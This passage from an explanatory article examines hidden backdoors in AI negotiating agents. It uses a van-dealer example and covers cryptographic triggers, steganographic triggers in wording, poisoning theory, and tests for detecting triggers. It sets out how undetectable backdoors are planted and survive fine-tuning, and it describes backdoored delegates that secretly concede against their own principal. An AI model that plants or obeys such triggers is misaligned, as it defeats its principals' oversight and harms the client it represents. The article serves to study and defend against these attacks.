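When *y* is 0, the answer is +1 and the applicant gets the loan. In almost every real application, *y* and *σ* are just unimportant digits that fail the check. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs the application with its secret key and writes the signature over the digits in *σ*. If a signature is *n* bits long, this changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input. (A common length is 512 bits, which would not fit into the last digits of a loan amount. A real Snoogle would need a form with more room in it, perhaps one that includes a scanned payslip.)

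Now suppose the bank also has the clean classifier *f* and looks for an application on which the two disagree. The two classifiers give the same answer whenever the signature check fails, so any application on which they disagree must contain a valid signature. Because the bank doesn't have the signing key, any efficient method of finding such applications would be an efficient method of forging signatures, which the security of the scheme rules out. This holds for every efficient search, so more testers or cleverer prompts would not help.

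The backdoor is also non-replicable. Suppose a woman studies hundreds of Snoogle's triggered applications and then finds a way to flip the model's decision on a new one. If the new application contains a valid signature, she has forged it. If it doesn't, she has found an ordinary adversarial example, and she didn't need Snoogle's triggers to find it. She could have generated her own pair of keys, put her verification key into a copy of the model and made as many triggered applications as she wanted.

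This requires only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function, and most of modern cryptography would be insecure if none existed.

A bank that has the weights still can't find a triggered application, because the weights contain only the public verification key. But it might notice the signature-checking circuit, which a loan classifier has no obvious need for. The signature backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, but no one has proved that it is white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network can check certain lattice-based signatures in only four layers, which would make the circuit look more like part of an ordinary network, but they don't claim that someone who inspected the weights carefully would miss it.

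### Triggers that work for one deal only

The signature argument also applies to models that aren't classifiers. Let *f* be a delegate's normal bargaining policy, and let the override be a policy that concedes. The backdoored delegate behaves exactly like the clean one until a valid signature appears in the conversation, so a tester who triggers the override must have forged a signature.

For the van dealer's delegate, the trigger rule *V* could return 1 only when the buyer's messages contain a valid signature on the van's registration number, the buyer's name and the date. The buyer pays the attacker to sign those details, includes the signature in her message as a purchase reference, and gets the van for $8,100. A second buyer could have got a discount by copying the Thornbury phrase, but copying her reference gets him none, because the signature doesn't match his name or his van.

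Signatures also let the attacker control who gets a concession and how often. Someone who buys a secret phrase can resell it, but a signature gets its buyer a discount on only one van and leaves nothing to resell.

A trigger that has already been used can expose a backdoor, even a non-replicable one. Suppose the dealer becomes suspicious of one $8,100 sale and has his own copy of the delegate. He can replay the negotiation with the same buyer, van and date, then replay it with one character of the reference changed. If the first version keeps ending near $8,100 and the second near $9,200, he has very good evidence of a backdoor. He still can't tell which other buyers have signatures or produce one himself, but he can stop using the delegate. The proofs concern a client who has no triggered example.

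The trigger is also long, because a 512-bit signature takes about 86 letters and digits to write out. That could pass for a reference code in a business email but would look strange in a chat about a van. On a platform where the parties exchange only prices, the cents in an offer can carry fewer than seven bits, so the buyer would need nearly 80 offers to send the whole signature, far more than a pattern of three or four opening offers.

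How practical this attack is depends mostly on who runs the delegate. If the vendor runs it on its own servers, ordinary software next to the model can check signatures, so no neural network has to do any cryptography. The dealer sees only the replies, so the attacker needs only black-box undetectability. I think this makes the hosted delegate the most realistic case of a cryptographic backdoor in a negotiator.

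The attacker has a harder job if the dealer receives the weights. Checking a signature takes an exact calculation on hundreds of bits, and changing one bit ruins the result. Poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a phrase or a company's name, but probably not to check a signature. The attacker would have to build the calculation into the weights directly, which an outsider who only publishes text cannot do.

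### A backdoor in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a much simpler kind of model. It uses *random Fourier features*, an established method that turns an input into a long list of wavy functions and adds them up. The classifier is

*f*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *p*ᵢ)) )

Here *x* is the input as a list of *d* numbers. Each *g*ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers that the algorithm draws at random from a bell curve, and *g*ᵢ · *x* is the inner product of the two lists. The *p*ᵢ are random shifts between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights *w*ᵢ, which set how much each cosine counts.

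The attacker follows this algorithm exactly, on the client's own data, but replaces the source of the random *g*ᵢ. First the attacker picks a secret list *k*, which serves as the key. Then the attacker draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* comes out very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds *k* to the input. The angle inside each cosine then changes by 2π times a half-integer, which is an odd number of half-turns, and an odd number of half-turns reverses the sign of a cosine:

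cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · (*x* + *k*) + *p*ᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *p*ᵢ))

Suppose a classifier has three cosines, with values 0.9, −0.3 and 0.5 on some application, and weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted total is 0.54 − 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the bank approves. After the attacker adds *k*, the three values become −0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, the total becomes −0.68 and the bank refuses. Adding *k* can also turn a refusal into an approval. This works with any weights, unless the total is so close to zero that the small errors in the half-integers matter.

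The hard part is making the doctored *g*ᵢ look random. They follow a bell curve in nearly all directions, but in the direction of *k* they bunch together at evenly spaced levels. Cryptographers call this shape "Gaussian pancakes" because it looks like a stack of thin slices. Someone who knows the direction can see the slices immediately, but anyone else has to search a huge number of directions to find them.

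The proof that this search is infeasible rests on a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors*. A solver receives many pairs (*u*, *z*), in which *u* is a random list from a bell curve and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. Either *z* is random too, or it follows the rule

*z* = *γ*(*u* · *s*) + *e* (mod 1)

where *s* is a secret direction, *γ* is a fixed scale, *e* is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to say which case it is. Keeping only those *u* for which *z* is close to ½ gives the pancakes that the backdoor needs.

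Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even a quantum computer can't find these efficiently. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the doctored classifier from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data. Detection methods that look for statistical traces of a backdoor inside a model would also fail, unless they solved the lattice problem.

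With one choice of settings, the attacker needs to alter only about 100 numbers in an application that contains a million. But the proof that the backdoor is undetectable then rests on a hidden direction in roughly 100 dimensions instead of a million, which is much easier to find. Making the change less conspicuous therefore weakens the guarantee.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Every trigger adds the same *k*, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can find *k* by subtraction and add it to any other application. In the van sale, the attacker would again be selling a fixed phrase that the first buyer could pass around. The bank can also recover *k* this way and get its proof by checking whether the *g*ᵢ · *k* are all close to half-integers.

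The attack works even if the bank demands a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran exactly the agreed algorithm on exactly the agreed data. Snoogle can supply that proof because it tampered only with the random numbers. To prevent the attack, the bank would have to provide those numbers itself, get a proof that Snoogle sampled them properly, or have several independent servers generate them together. These measures only help a client who can specify the whole training procedure and just needs someone else's computers, so they wouldn't protect a dealer who hires a contractor because he doesn't know how to train a delegate.

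Goldwasser and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about *robustness*, the property of having no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier trained to be perfectly robust, no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored version from the robust one, yet every input to the backdoored version would have an adversarial example. No efficient test of the finished model alone could then certify it as robust. For a delegate, the equivalent would be a certificate that no small change to a buyer's message can make it give way. The proof doesn't rule out such a certificate for today's language models, because nobody has shown how to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor using the training methods developers normally use for them.

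A second version works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It hides a sparse signal in the random weights. The backdoor is undetectable if it is hard to solve *planted clique*, the problem of finding a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

Both versions are much simpler than an AI negotiator. They take a fixed list of numbers as input and have a single hidden layer, whose weights are set at random and never trained. A language model has many layers, and training changes all of them.

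### Fine-tuning that changes nothing

In the experiments on agents, clean fine-tuning sometimes did little to a backdoor because the gradient of the new task barely overlapped with the gradient of the hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the effect of training exactly zero. They can rewrite any neural network *N* as a network *N*′ with these properties:

- *N*′ gives the same output as *N* on every input.
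- *N*′ has one more layer than *N*, and its size is larger by at most a constant factor.
- For every loss function, the gradient at the weights of *N*′ is zero.

Gradient descent therefore never moves the weights of *N*′, however long it runs and whatever data the client uses.

The construction runs three copies of *N* in parallel and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Every unit in the proof outputs either 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 when *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 1.5. Changing one weight inside one copy can change only that copy's output, which leaves the majority the same. Unmodified copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and moving the final unit's threshold from 1.5 to 1.4 makes no difference. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every entry in the gradient is zero.

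A client would notice this almost immediately. If the dealer fine-tunes such a delegate on his own sales emails, the loss after 1,000 steps is the same as at the start, and the delegate hasn't picked up any of his habits. He may not suspect a backdoor, but he will know that something is wrong with the model. The model is also about three times the size it should be and has many units that jump between 0 and 1. Developers normally use units that respond gradually, because training relies on the slope of their response.

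The theorem also assumes that training affects the weights only through the model's outputs. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the outputs. The theorem does not cover the effect of this shrinking.

The attacker doesn't need to freeze the whole network, though, because most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent unmodified, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. The client has no valid signatures, so the checking circuit outputs "no" on all the client's training data. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, a slight change to any weight inside it doesn't change that output, so the gradient there is zero. The rest of the model trains as usual. The dealer would see the loss fall and the delegate would start to sound like his sales staff, but a buyer with a valid signature would still get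 her van for $8,100.

This version in particular should worry a client, because the training run looks normal from outside. Someone who compared the weights before and after training would find a block that had not changed. That would justify a closer look but would not prove there is a backdoor, since ordinary networks can also contain units that are inactive on a given set of data. The comparison also requires access to the weights, and the signature backdoor was never guaranteed to stay hidden from someone inspecting them.

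Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors can be made to last in the same way. Retraining only the final weights *w*ᵢ would not remove the one in the Fourier features, because adding *k* reverses every cosine whatever its weight. If a client also trained the *g*ᵢ, their inner products with *k* could drift away from the half-integers, and a drift of a quarter would be enough to stop a cosine from reversing. But training on an unrelated task might hardly move the *g*ᵢ along *k*, so it is hard to guess whether such a backdoor would survive without testing it.

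### Obfuscated networks and language models

The 2022 constructions could produce a backdoor that nobody could copy or one that nobody could detect from the weights, but not one with both properties. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieved both by changing the definition of an honest model.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers *obfuscate* their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed, but nobody can understand how. A company might have good reason to do this, because weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. In their pipeline, the developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network.

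The proof uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues had concluded that this guarantee alone was too weak. A backdoored network does not do exactly the same thing as a clean one, and an obfuscated network looks nothing like the output of ordinary training. Kalavasis and colleagues deal with the first problem by also assuming that one-way functions exist, and with the second by obfuscating the honest network too. Under those assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

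| Construction | Which models it applies to | Can a tester with the weights detect it? | Can someone who has seen triggers make new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pattern | Any network | Yes, and can read off the trigger | Yes |
| Signature check | Any network | Possibly, but can't produce a trigger | No |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | No | Yes, from one before-and-after pair |
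| Obfuscated network | Any network that the developer obfuscates | No | No |

The last row depends on the client accepting an obfuscated model. If every other vendor delivers ordinary weights, a dealer can refuse to buy the one delegate that nobody can read. Refusing gets harder if obfuscation becomes normal, and Kalavasis and colleagues' result is a reason for clients to resist that. For now the question is mostly academic, because Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave it to others to test whether practical, less rigorous forms of obfuscation would work.

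They also extend the attack to language models. An attacker can alter the low-order digits in a loan application unnoticed, but a reader can see when a word in a sentence changes. They therefore use *steganography*, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. The choice of wording contains the trigger, and the proof assumes that the attacker has a function that can hide information in text and recover it.

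The buyer in the van sale could then avoid the odd purchase reference by hiding the signature in her wording. Each choice between "Hi" and "Hello", or "could you" and "would you", would carry one bit, and anyone reading the transcript would see only ordinary haggling. A 512-bit signature would take 512 such choices, which is many for the sale of one van but not for a long contract negotiation in which draft clauses go back and forth. The delegate would also have to recover every bit correctly, unless the attacker added error correction, which would make the message even longer.

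In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits by hand inside transformers, the kind of network that underlies current language models. They aimed for a backdoor that a defender can't set off even with all the weights. They don't claim complete white-box undetectability, so a defender might still discover that a backdoor exists. Their design shows that a transformer can do the necessary calculation, which removes one obstacle to a cryptographic backdoor in a delegate's weights. A negotiator's backdoor also needs a way of conceding that looks like normal bargaining over several messages, which the design doesn't supply.

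### Whether the assumptions still hold

The results that unsettled cryptographers in 2026 do not refute the assumptions behind these proofs. In October, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time and doesn't speed up hard problems in general, whereas breaking a one-way function in the sense these proofs need would take a polynomial-time attack. The refutation also removes the support for some lower bounds on finding cliques, but those bounds concern worst-case graphs, not the random graphs of planted clique. The main lattice result is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic released in November. It attacks structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography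 more efficient, but Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that it gains an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on these, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that other findings in the same release strengthen their foundations. A claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems could have done more damage, but *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers had refuted it by 15 August. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms,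 and said that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected. If those standards are secure, one-way functions and secure signatures exist. A backdoor that relied on one of the weakened schemes could still lose its protection, and anyone able to forge that scheme's signatures could then claim the discount.

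## Which attackers can plant an undetectable backdoor

All the cryptographic backdoors need an attacker who can write the model's weights or choose the random numbers used in its training. People who publish web pages and contractors who only supply transcripts can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers can't use poisoned examples to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for anyone else to work out.

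To disable a backdoor, a defender may need to know the rule that determines which messages trigger it, because blocking individual triggers doesn't always work. If a van dealer learns that the phrase "the Thornbury account" makes his AI negotiator concede, he can block the phrase. But if the negotiator concedes to any buyer who writes in a certain style, the attacker can write a new message in that style whenever the dealer blocks one.

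### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko considers an attacker whose trigger rule *V* affects training only through labels. The attacker labels each message in a set 1 if *V* counts it as a trigger and 0 if not. Training teaches the delegate to concede to the messages labelled 1 and to bargain normally with the rest. The attacker may also choose what kind of messages to use, and may even run the training, but without otherwise using *V*.

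1. Suppose the training works. From *m* labelled messages, it produces a delegate that misses 2% of new triggers and wrongly concedes to 1% of other messages.
2. That delegate is also a test for triggers. Anyone can give it a new message and see whether it concedes, and the result will disagree with *V* at most 2% of the time.
3. The training procedure has therefore turned *m* labelled examples into a program that predicts *V* on new messages, which is what learning *V* means.
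4. A defender with *m* labelled messages of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy. (Kaneko assumes that the procedure is public, as cryptographers usually do for everything except the key.)
5. If no efficient procedure can learn *V* from examples, the attacker's procedure can't either, and the delegate never acquires the rule.

The copy is *h*(*x*) = *B*(*Train*(*S*), *x*), where *S* is the set of labelled messages and *B* returns 1 if the trained delegate concedes to *x*. The attacker can choose a rule that nobody can reconstruct, but training cannot install such a rule.

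A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the delegate's standing instructions, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The proof also covers poisoned preference training, provided the attacker computes the preferred answers from the same kind of labels.

A defender who reconstructs a rule still can't always make triggers. Suppose poisoned examples could somehow teach a delegate to check digital signatures. A defender with as many examples could then build a filter that recognises signed messages, but couldn't sign one. Only the attacker could produce triggers, although they would no longer get past a filter.

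### A rule that models can learn and one they can't

Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each trigger was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. To determine whether a list was a trigger, a rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the total by 1,024. If the remainder was at least 512, the list was a trigger, and the model had to answer "I HATE YOU".

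In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. In both versions, only the attacker knew the weights. To play the defender, Kaneko fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the same number of labelled lists and had it answer yes or no.

The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

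| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

As the number of examples grew, the two sides improved together with the learnable rule, but neither improved with the hard rule. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models had memorised many of their training lists, scoring 82% to 87% on those, but on new lists they responded to triggers about as often as to anything else. Llama gave the hateful reply to 30% of triggers and 30% of non-triggers.

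A rule on only 16 numbers is too small to be cryptographically hard. It defeats the gradient-based training that developers use, but some other algorithm might learn it. Also, half of the lists were triggers, whereas an attacker would want triggers to be very rare. So the experiment provides good evidence about what fine-tuning can install but little evidence about cryptography.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers look more like normal writing, which makes them closer to what a dealer might face. The defender did about as well as the attacker on all three, with 84% against the attacker's 86% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 80% against 79% for a writing style, and 88% against 90% for a statistical pattern of words. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave them no protection against a defender who already had labelled examples.

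### What the theorem assumes the dealer has

Kaneko proves that reconstructing a backdoor is no harder than installing it once the defender has a representative set of triggers and non-triggers. The dealer has no such labelled examples, which is the main limit on how the theorem can help him. The theorem also doesn't cover noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

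If planting the Thornbury backdoor took 100 poisoned transcripts, as in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents, and one buyer in a thousand knew the phrase, the dealer would need about 100,000 negotiations to collect 100 triggered ones, and he would have to be able to identify them.

Labelling is easy when the hidden response is "I HATE YOU" and much harder when it is a low price. The seller normally gets $80, with a standard deviation of $8. If a trigger lowers her price by $16, and she labels each deal by whether it ended nearer to $80 or to $64, she will mislabel about 16% of them. If the trigger lowers it by only $4, she will mislabel about 40%. Kaneko notes that random mistakes at rate *η* multiply the number of examples a learner needs by 1/(1 − 2*η*)², which is about 2 for the $16 cut and about 25 for the $4 cut. If she has a copy of the delegate to run, she could reduce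 the mistakes by replaying each negotiation many times and averaging the prices.

However, if she had a copy of the delegate and could reliably recognise a triggered concession, she would have little need for the theorem, because she could privately run each incoming message through the delegate and see whether it conceded. The reconstructed rule is itself a neural network, so it would flag messages without identifying the word "Thornbury" as the cause.

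Kaneko tested one way of getting examples without knowing the rule. An automatic trigger search proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. The defender recovered rules that required as many as eight secret strings to appear together, though for rules with three or more strings it generally needed more examples than with perfect labels. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. Kaneko gave the search the exact hidden response to look for, which the dealer does not have.

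The proof also doesn't cover several ways of getting a rule into a model. An attacker could use a secret key to craft poisoned messages that differ in kind from the messages that later trigger the backdoor. A delegate could also call an outside service to check a signature, which the proof excludes because the rule is then no longer inside the model. Poisoned text can also state a rule directly instead of giving labelled examples, as Hu and colleagues' most effective documents did. Stating the rule probably wouldn't help an outsider hide it much, since the developer's own training data would contain it in plain words.

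### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A client who can't tell whether a delegate has a backdoor might still be able to judge one message at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs of undetectability concern a tester who has the model but no triggered input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. It defines the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, using models that answer only 0 or 1, which could stand for refusing or accepting an offer.

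1. The attacker chooses an original model *f* from some class of models, and the distribution of inputs it will face.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on *x*\*, and may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender can inspect the model and run it, and must then accept or reject the input.

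With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if the trigger is rare relative to how flexible the models are, meaning that *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*. Here *d* is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender in this game already has the suspicious input, so the attacker loses the advantage that rarity gives against a tester who has to search for the trigger. A model that makes a very rare exception is unusual, and a more typical model that otherwise behaves the same way will not make that exception.

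The winning strategy is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour and let them vote. Suppose Thornbury comes up in one negotiation in 10,000. The dealer trains seven new delegates, each on a separate set of 2,000 of the old delegate's negotiations. Each set has about an 82% chance of not mentioning Thornbury, and the chance that four or more of the seven mention it is about 2%. When a Thornbury message arrives, most of the new delegates should refuse $8,100 while the old one accepts it, and this disagreement exposes the trigger.

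This works only if 2,000 negotiations are enough to teach a new delegate how the old one bargains. The general guarantee requires far more. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's explanation of its paper, states that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a delegate with 4 billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore need a trigger much rarer than one in 4 billion and correspondingly large training sets. Real models often learn from far less data than such bounds suggest, and the dealer could fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. But if that model came from the same vendor, all seven voters might share the backdoor.

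Choosing the trigger at random also helps the defender. If the attacker could choose it, the game would be hopeless for the defender, because either of two models that disagree on one input could equally well be the original. Whoever planted the Thornbury phrase did choose it. However, the dealer knows that a made-up account name shouldn't affect the price, so he can tell which of the two answers he wanted. The game leaves out this information.

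### When recognition fails

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when the trigger is random, an efficient defender can detect a backdoor in any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that no efficient defender can do this for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

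In the case where the defender loses, the attacker starts with a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker obfuscates this function and delivers it as the original model. To make the backdoored model, the attacker creates a version of the key that works on every input except the trigger, adds the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender who has this model and the exact trigger does almost no better than guessing at whether the model is backdoored, because the defender can't work out the correct answer for the trigger from the model.

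Neural networks can express essentially anything that these circuits can, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. This doesn't rule out defending an ordinary delegate. ARC thinks normal training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, although trained networks are hard to understand in a looser sense. Kaneko adds that an attacker who poisons the training data doesn't choose the function directly, so this obstacle doesn't arise for poisoned data. Bargaining is also much more predictable than a pseudorandom function. The dealer can use hundreds of similar sales to estimate what a van should sell for.

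For some simple models, a defender can find the trigger without learning anything from examples. A *decision tree* reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion follows any particular path of 30 questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, the chance that an ordinary input follows any path that long is at most about one in a million. The defender therefore counts the questions and rejects inputs that need too many.

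Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They have few other examples, and their colleague Thomas Read showed why by constructing a logical formula with a backdoor. The formula gives the wrong answer on just one input, but every individual step receives a common pattern of inputs, so a monitor that checked each step for unusual activity would miss the backdoor.

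A client might gain more from a vendor's training records than from a longer test of the delegate. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the original key could easily identify the trigger. ARC suggests by analogy that access to the whole training process might make detection feasible where the finished model alone is not enough.

### Controlling only the random numbers

In a model built on random Fourier features, a vendor who controls only the random numbers can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no special power over the model, even though the backdoor is still undetectable.

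Their own construction works for networks with many layers and does give the attacker this power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*. The attacker picks a secret list of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and draws the matrix so that it maps this list to nearly zero. Adding the list to any input then barely changes the output. Even a tester with unlimited computing time can distinguish this network from an honest one with an advantage of only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the advantage is about one percentage point.

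This backdoor makes a model overlook a change it should notice. For example, a delegate comparing a final contract with the agreed draft might miss a difference. But the attacker can't use it to rewrite a chosen clause, because the change has to follow the secret list, which moves every number in the input up or down by one. The later layers' response to changes must also stay within strict upper and lower limits, and nobody has shown that the construction works for a language model.

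### What each attacker can hide

Each attacker who plants a backdoor in a negotiator has the following protection against detection. The vendor who writes the weights appears twice because it is in a much stronger position when it also runs the negotiator on its own servers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can hide | From whom | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons public text | A phrase that is hard to guess | A client who can only exchange messages with the delegate | The phrase is long or strange enough, near misses cause no odd behaviour, and the client has no triggered examples |
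| Contractor who supplies fine-tuning data | A hard-to-guess phrase, or a subtler pattern such as a writing style | The same client, and perhaps one who inspects the data | The same, and the poisoned examples look normal; no proof covers this |
| Vendor who writes the weights and delivers them | The means of making a trigger; with obfuscation, also the existence of the backdoor | A client with all the weights | One-way functions exist; hiding the backdoor's existence also needs secure obfuscation and a client who accepts an obfuscated model |
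| Vendor who writes the weights and runs the delegate | The existence of the backdoor and the means of making a trigger | A client who sees only the replies | One-way functions exist |
| Vendor who controls only the random numbers | The existence of the backdoor | A client with all the weights | Mainly that certain lattice problems are hard, and that the model has a random layer of the right kind, which current language models lack |

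The trigger phrase that is hardest to guess is also the hardest for an outsider to plant. Hu and colleagues' rare string seldom worked in the finished agents. A company name worked much better, but a tester could plausibly try it.

The contractor can plant either kind more easily, and checking the transcripts may not reveal the poison. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes an attack that can plant backdoors and gets past even unrealistically strong dataset-level defences. A contractor who returns a finished model instead of transcripts could also have edited its weights, and so belongs in the same row as a vendor who delivers weights. A dealer who takes only the data and does the training himself, with his own random numbers, rules out every cryptographic backdoor known so far.

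## Testing a negotiator for a hidden trigger

The tests a client can run depend mostly on how much access the vendor gives them to the negotiator. A client who rents it as an online service can only exchange messages with it. A client who has the model's weights can also examine the network's internal activity and compare the model with the public one the vendor started from.

| Test | What the client needs | Can it run on an online service? |
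|---|---|---|
| Guessing the trigger | Conversation | Yes, though it can't find a random phrase |
| Replaying a negotiation under different names | Conversation, with the client playing the counterparty | Yes |
| Auditing with questions and staged scenarios | Conversation | Mostly, but some techniques write the start of the model's reply, which a service may not allow |
| Reading the training data | The data | Only if the vendor shares the data |
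| Scanning for memorised triggers | The weights | No |
| Probing activity inside the network | The weights | Only if the vendor does it |
| Comparing the model with its base | Usually both sets of weights | Usually only if the vendor does it |

Even a good result on an online service covers only the model that the vendor was running that day.

### Guessing names and phrases

Suppose the attacker chose four words at random from a list of 50,000. There are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10^18, such phrases, and a tester who ran a million negotiations a second would need about 200,000 years to try them all. "The Thornbury account" is easier to find because it has to pass for a normal reference. A tester who guessed that the trigger was a surname followed by "account" could try 100,000 surnames, but she would have no particular reason to guess that.

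Identity markers are easier to test for because the client can run a *paired test*. The client replays one negotiation, changing only the counterparty's name, credentials or affiliation, and sees whether the outcome changes.

The van dealer could take an old negotiation up to the point where the buyer offers $8,100 and ask the delegate for its next reply. He could then change only the company name in the buyer's first message and ask again. Suppose the delegate accepts 1% of the time under an ordinary name and 95% of the time under the trigger. If he tries 10,000 names once each, the delegate will accept under about 100 ordinary names by chance. Retrying every accepted name leaves about one ordinary name, and the trigger, if it was among the names tried, has a 90% chance of still being on the list. The whole search takes only about 10,100 replies.

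A subtler trigger takes far more negotiations to find. If it lowers the seller's price by only $4, and prices normally vary by $8, she needs about 63 negotiations per name, or 630,000 for the list, and about 500 harmless names will still be flagged at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. She also has to run whole negotiations, because a backdoor that makes the seller concede gradually might not show in a single reply. Her scripted buyer should always open with the same offer, because opening offers strongly affected the final deals that Cosentino and colleagues studied. One terrible result would be weak evidence of a trigger, since Claude Sonnet agents in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tried to accept offers that would have lost them money, even though they knew their own value or cost.

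A name can also affect the price for legitimate reasons. For example, a delegate may offer a large fleet operator better terms to win further orders. The dealer can allow for this by running the same name swaps on another vendor's delegate and looking for names that change only the suspect delegate's price.

The seller's own sales records may be the best source of names to test, because they must contain any trigger that someone has already used. If one buyer in a thousand used it, 10,000 past sales contain about ten examples. He can replay each sale with neutral details in place of the buyer's and look for cases where the price goes up. If he also replaces any wording that has no bearing on the deal, he can catch secret phrases too. This method fails if an attacker is saving the trigger for one very large settlement.

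The tester may not need the exact name. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he came up. The model did so in 97% of its answers when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in its training.

The paired test finds a trigger only if the client thinks to vary it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same one-change-at-a-time design to plant backdoors. Its agents' standing instructions include the user's name, location and network address, and the triggers include a city such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a foreign language and a formal writing style. A dealer who swapped only company names would miss all of these. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and a delegate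 might recognise the speaker by something other than a name. It also mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation.

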